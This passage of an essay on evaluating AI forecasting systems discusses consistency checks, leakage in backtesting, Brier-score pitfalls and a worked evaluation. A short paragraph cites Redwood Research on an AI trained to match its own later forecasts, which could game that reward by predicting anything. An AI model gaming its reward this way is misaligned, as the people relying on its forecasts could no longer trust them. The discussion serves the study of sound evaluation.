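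It is also easier to make consistent errors in long-range forecasts than FutureSearch suggests. Suppose a forecaster overestimates economic growth by one percentage point a year. After one year, the economy will be only about 1% smaller than forecast. After 30 years, the forecast will be roughly 35% too high, and related forecasts of incomes, energy use and tax revenue may be too high as well. These forecasts could all be coherent with one another because they share one mistaken assumption.

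Some evidence suggests that rankings change even over short horizons. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in two kinds of agent software. On questions 30 days ahead, the two setups were equally accurate. At 60 days, one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other about 0.145, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. This evidence is modest because FutureSearch made many comparisons. But if accuracy at one month doesn't reliably predict accuracy at two, it is risky to assume that a pattern found over two months will hold for ten years.

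Existing long-range tests don't settle the matter. Andrews and Sarkar's ten-year questions were about a stock's return on a single day ten years away, not its growth over the decade, so a model can answer them with much the same reasoning it uses for tomorrow's return.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* identifies a related danger in training an AI by rewarding forecasts that match its own later ones. In the setup it discusses, the last forecast is scored against the outcome. Without that score, the AI could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. Consistency checks on questions about 2050 also lack a score against the outcome.

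### Testing on past questions

The main alternative is backtesting, in which a system forecasts events that have already been settled, using only information from before the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows that backtesting is harder than it sounds.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator asks a system to imagine it is 2021 and predict whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can know the answer in 2025 only if it is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Evaluators can avoid this by including only questions whose results they would know by now whatever the outcome.

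Many questions written from news articles are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. This criticism also applies to the news questions in the 2024 consistency study, so it affects some of the evidence that links coherence with accuracy.

Searches also leak information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about US politics, although the date had no special link to politics until 2021. Some pages had wrong dates, and the search engine's rankings reflected which topics had mattered since then. Using frozen copies of web pages fixes the dates, but not necessarily the rankings.

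A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o's responses normally denied any knowledge of events after October 2023. When a prompt said that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Using only events after a model's release avoids uncertainty about whether its training data included them.

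Even without leaks, a good score may not indicate skill. A system that finds a prediction market's price can copy it, so Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

A forecaster can also gamble by giving overconfident answers. Suppose many questions depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win gets either 0 or 1. That averages 0.5, which is worse, but it beats the honest forecaster half the time, so a ranking of many forecasters may have a lucky gambler at the top. Testing over several separate periods can catch this strategy, but consistency checks can't, because the gambler's forecasts are coherent.

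The Brier score also gives little credit for skill with rare events. On a test where half the events happen 50% of the time and half happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% for all the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who says 5% for every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.099. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although someone worried about disasters might prefer the first.

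FutureSearch's BTF-3 test addresses some of these problems. It has 1,907 settled questions, with frozen web pages and a separate cutoff date for each question. One pass costs about $2,000 and takes hours. FutureSearch compares systems question by question, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty, but halving the uncertainty still takes four times as many questions. FutureSearch also acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly, and treats live tournaments as the final test. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* also lists results, but they come from FutureSearch's website, so they are not an independent check.

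Backtesting is therefore better than consistency checks for measuring short-range accuracy, provided that the evaluator controls the leaks. It can't measure accuracy over decades.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a government agency needs forecasts about 2040 and is considering two systems, A and B. The results below are invented unless a source is named.

The evaluator fixes the versions of both systems before writing the questions, so neither developer could have trained on them. Half of the 400 events concern 2040, and the other half have known outcomes from after the systems' release. The evaluator adds an opposite for each event, some conditional questions and some lists of outcomes, and has people check the logical links.

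Each question then goes to both systems in four clearly different wordings, twice per wording, from separate sessions and accounts. The repeats show how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. The events and their opposites alone require 6,400 forecasts per system. At about a dollar each, FutureSearch's figure for one agent forecast, that costs about 6,400 dollars per system.

The next step is to report noise and persistent incoherence separately. For one event and its opposite, the answers might exceed 100% by these amounts, in percentage points:

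| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | +12 | +8 | +10 | +10 | +10 | 10 |
| System B | +22 | −10 | −14 | +10 | +2 | 14 |

B's contradictions are larger on average, but they mostly cancel out. Potash's method, adapted to four wordings, estimates A's persistent part at about 10 points and its noise at 1.6, compared with zero and 17 for B. One pair is far too little evidence, so the evaluator combines results from all pairs and reports the uncertainty. B's noise is still a defect for anyone who asks a question only once.

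If a developer uses a correction step, the evaluator reports results with and without it. Suppose the step is a review that cuts the persistent part of A's incoherence from 10 points to 1, while A's Brier score on the known outcomes changes from 0.170 to 0.171. The review has made A's forecasts easier to combine, but no more accurate.

To find out what A's persistent incoherence says about its accuracy, the evaluator needs more systems, say 20, and a measure of their general ability. The correlation between incoherence and Brier score with ability held constant is

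$$r_{IB\cdot G}=\frac{r_{IB}-r_{IG}\,r_{BG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{IG}^2)(1-r_{BG}^2)}},$$

where $I$ is incoherence, $B$ is the Brier score and $G$ is the error rate on a general test. In the 2024 study by Paleka and colleagues, $r_{IB}$ was 0.62 and $r_{BG}$ was 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites. If $r_{IG}$ were 0.7, the correlation would fall from 0.62 to 0.39. Choosing 20 systems of similar ability would be a stronger control.

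Finally, the evaluator uses the known outcomes to estimate the likelihood ratio. Suppose that six of the ten less accurate systems are persistently incoherent, compared with one of the ten more accurate ones. These rates match the 60% and 10% from the start of the section and give a ratio of six, but with so few systems, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The evaluator should also calculate the rates separately for questions one, three and six months ahead. If the two groups' rates converge as the horizon lengthens, A's contradictions should be treated as weak evidence about its forecasts for 2040. If the rates stay apart, the contradictions are evidence against those forecasts, though weaker than the ratio of six suggests, because 2040 is much further away than six months.
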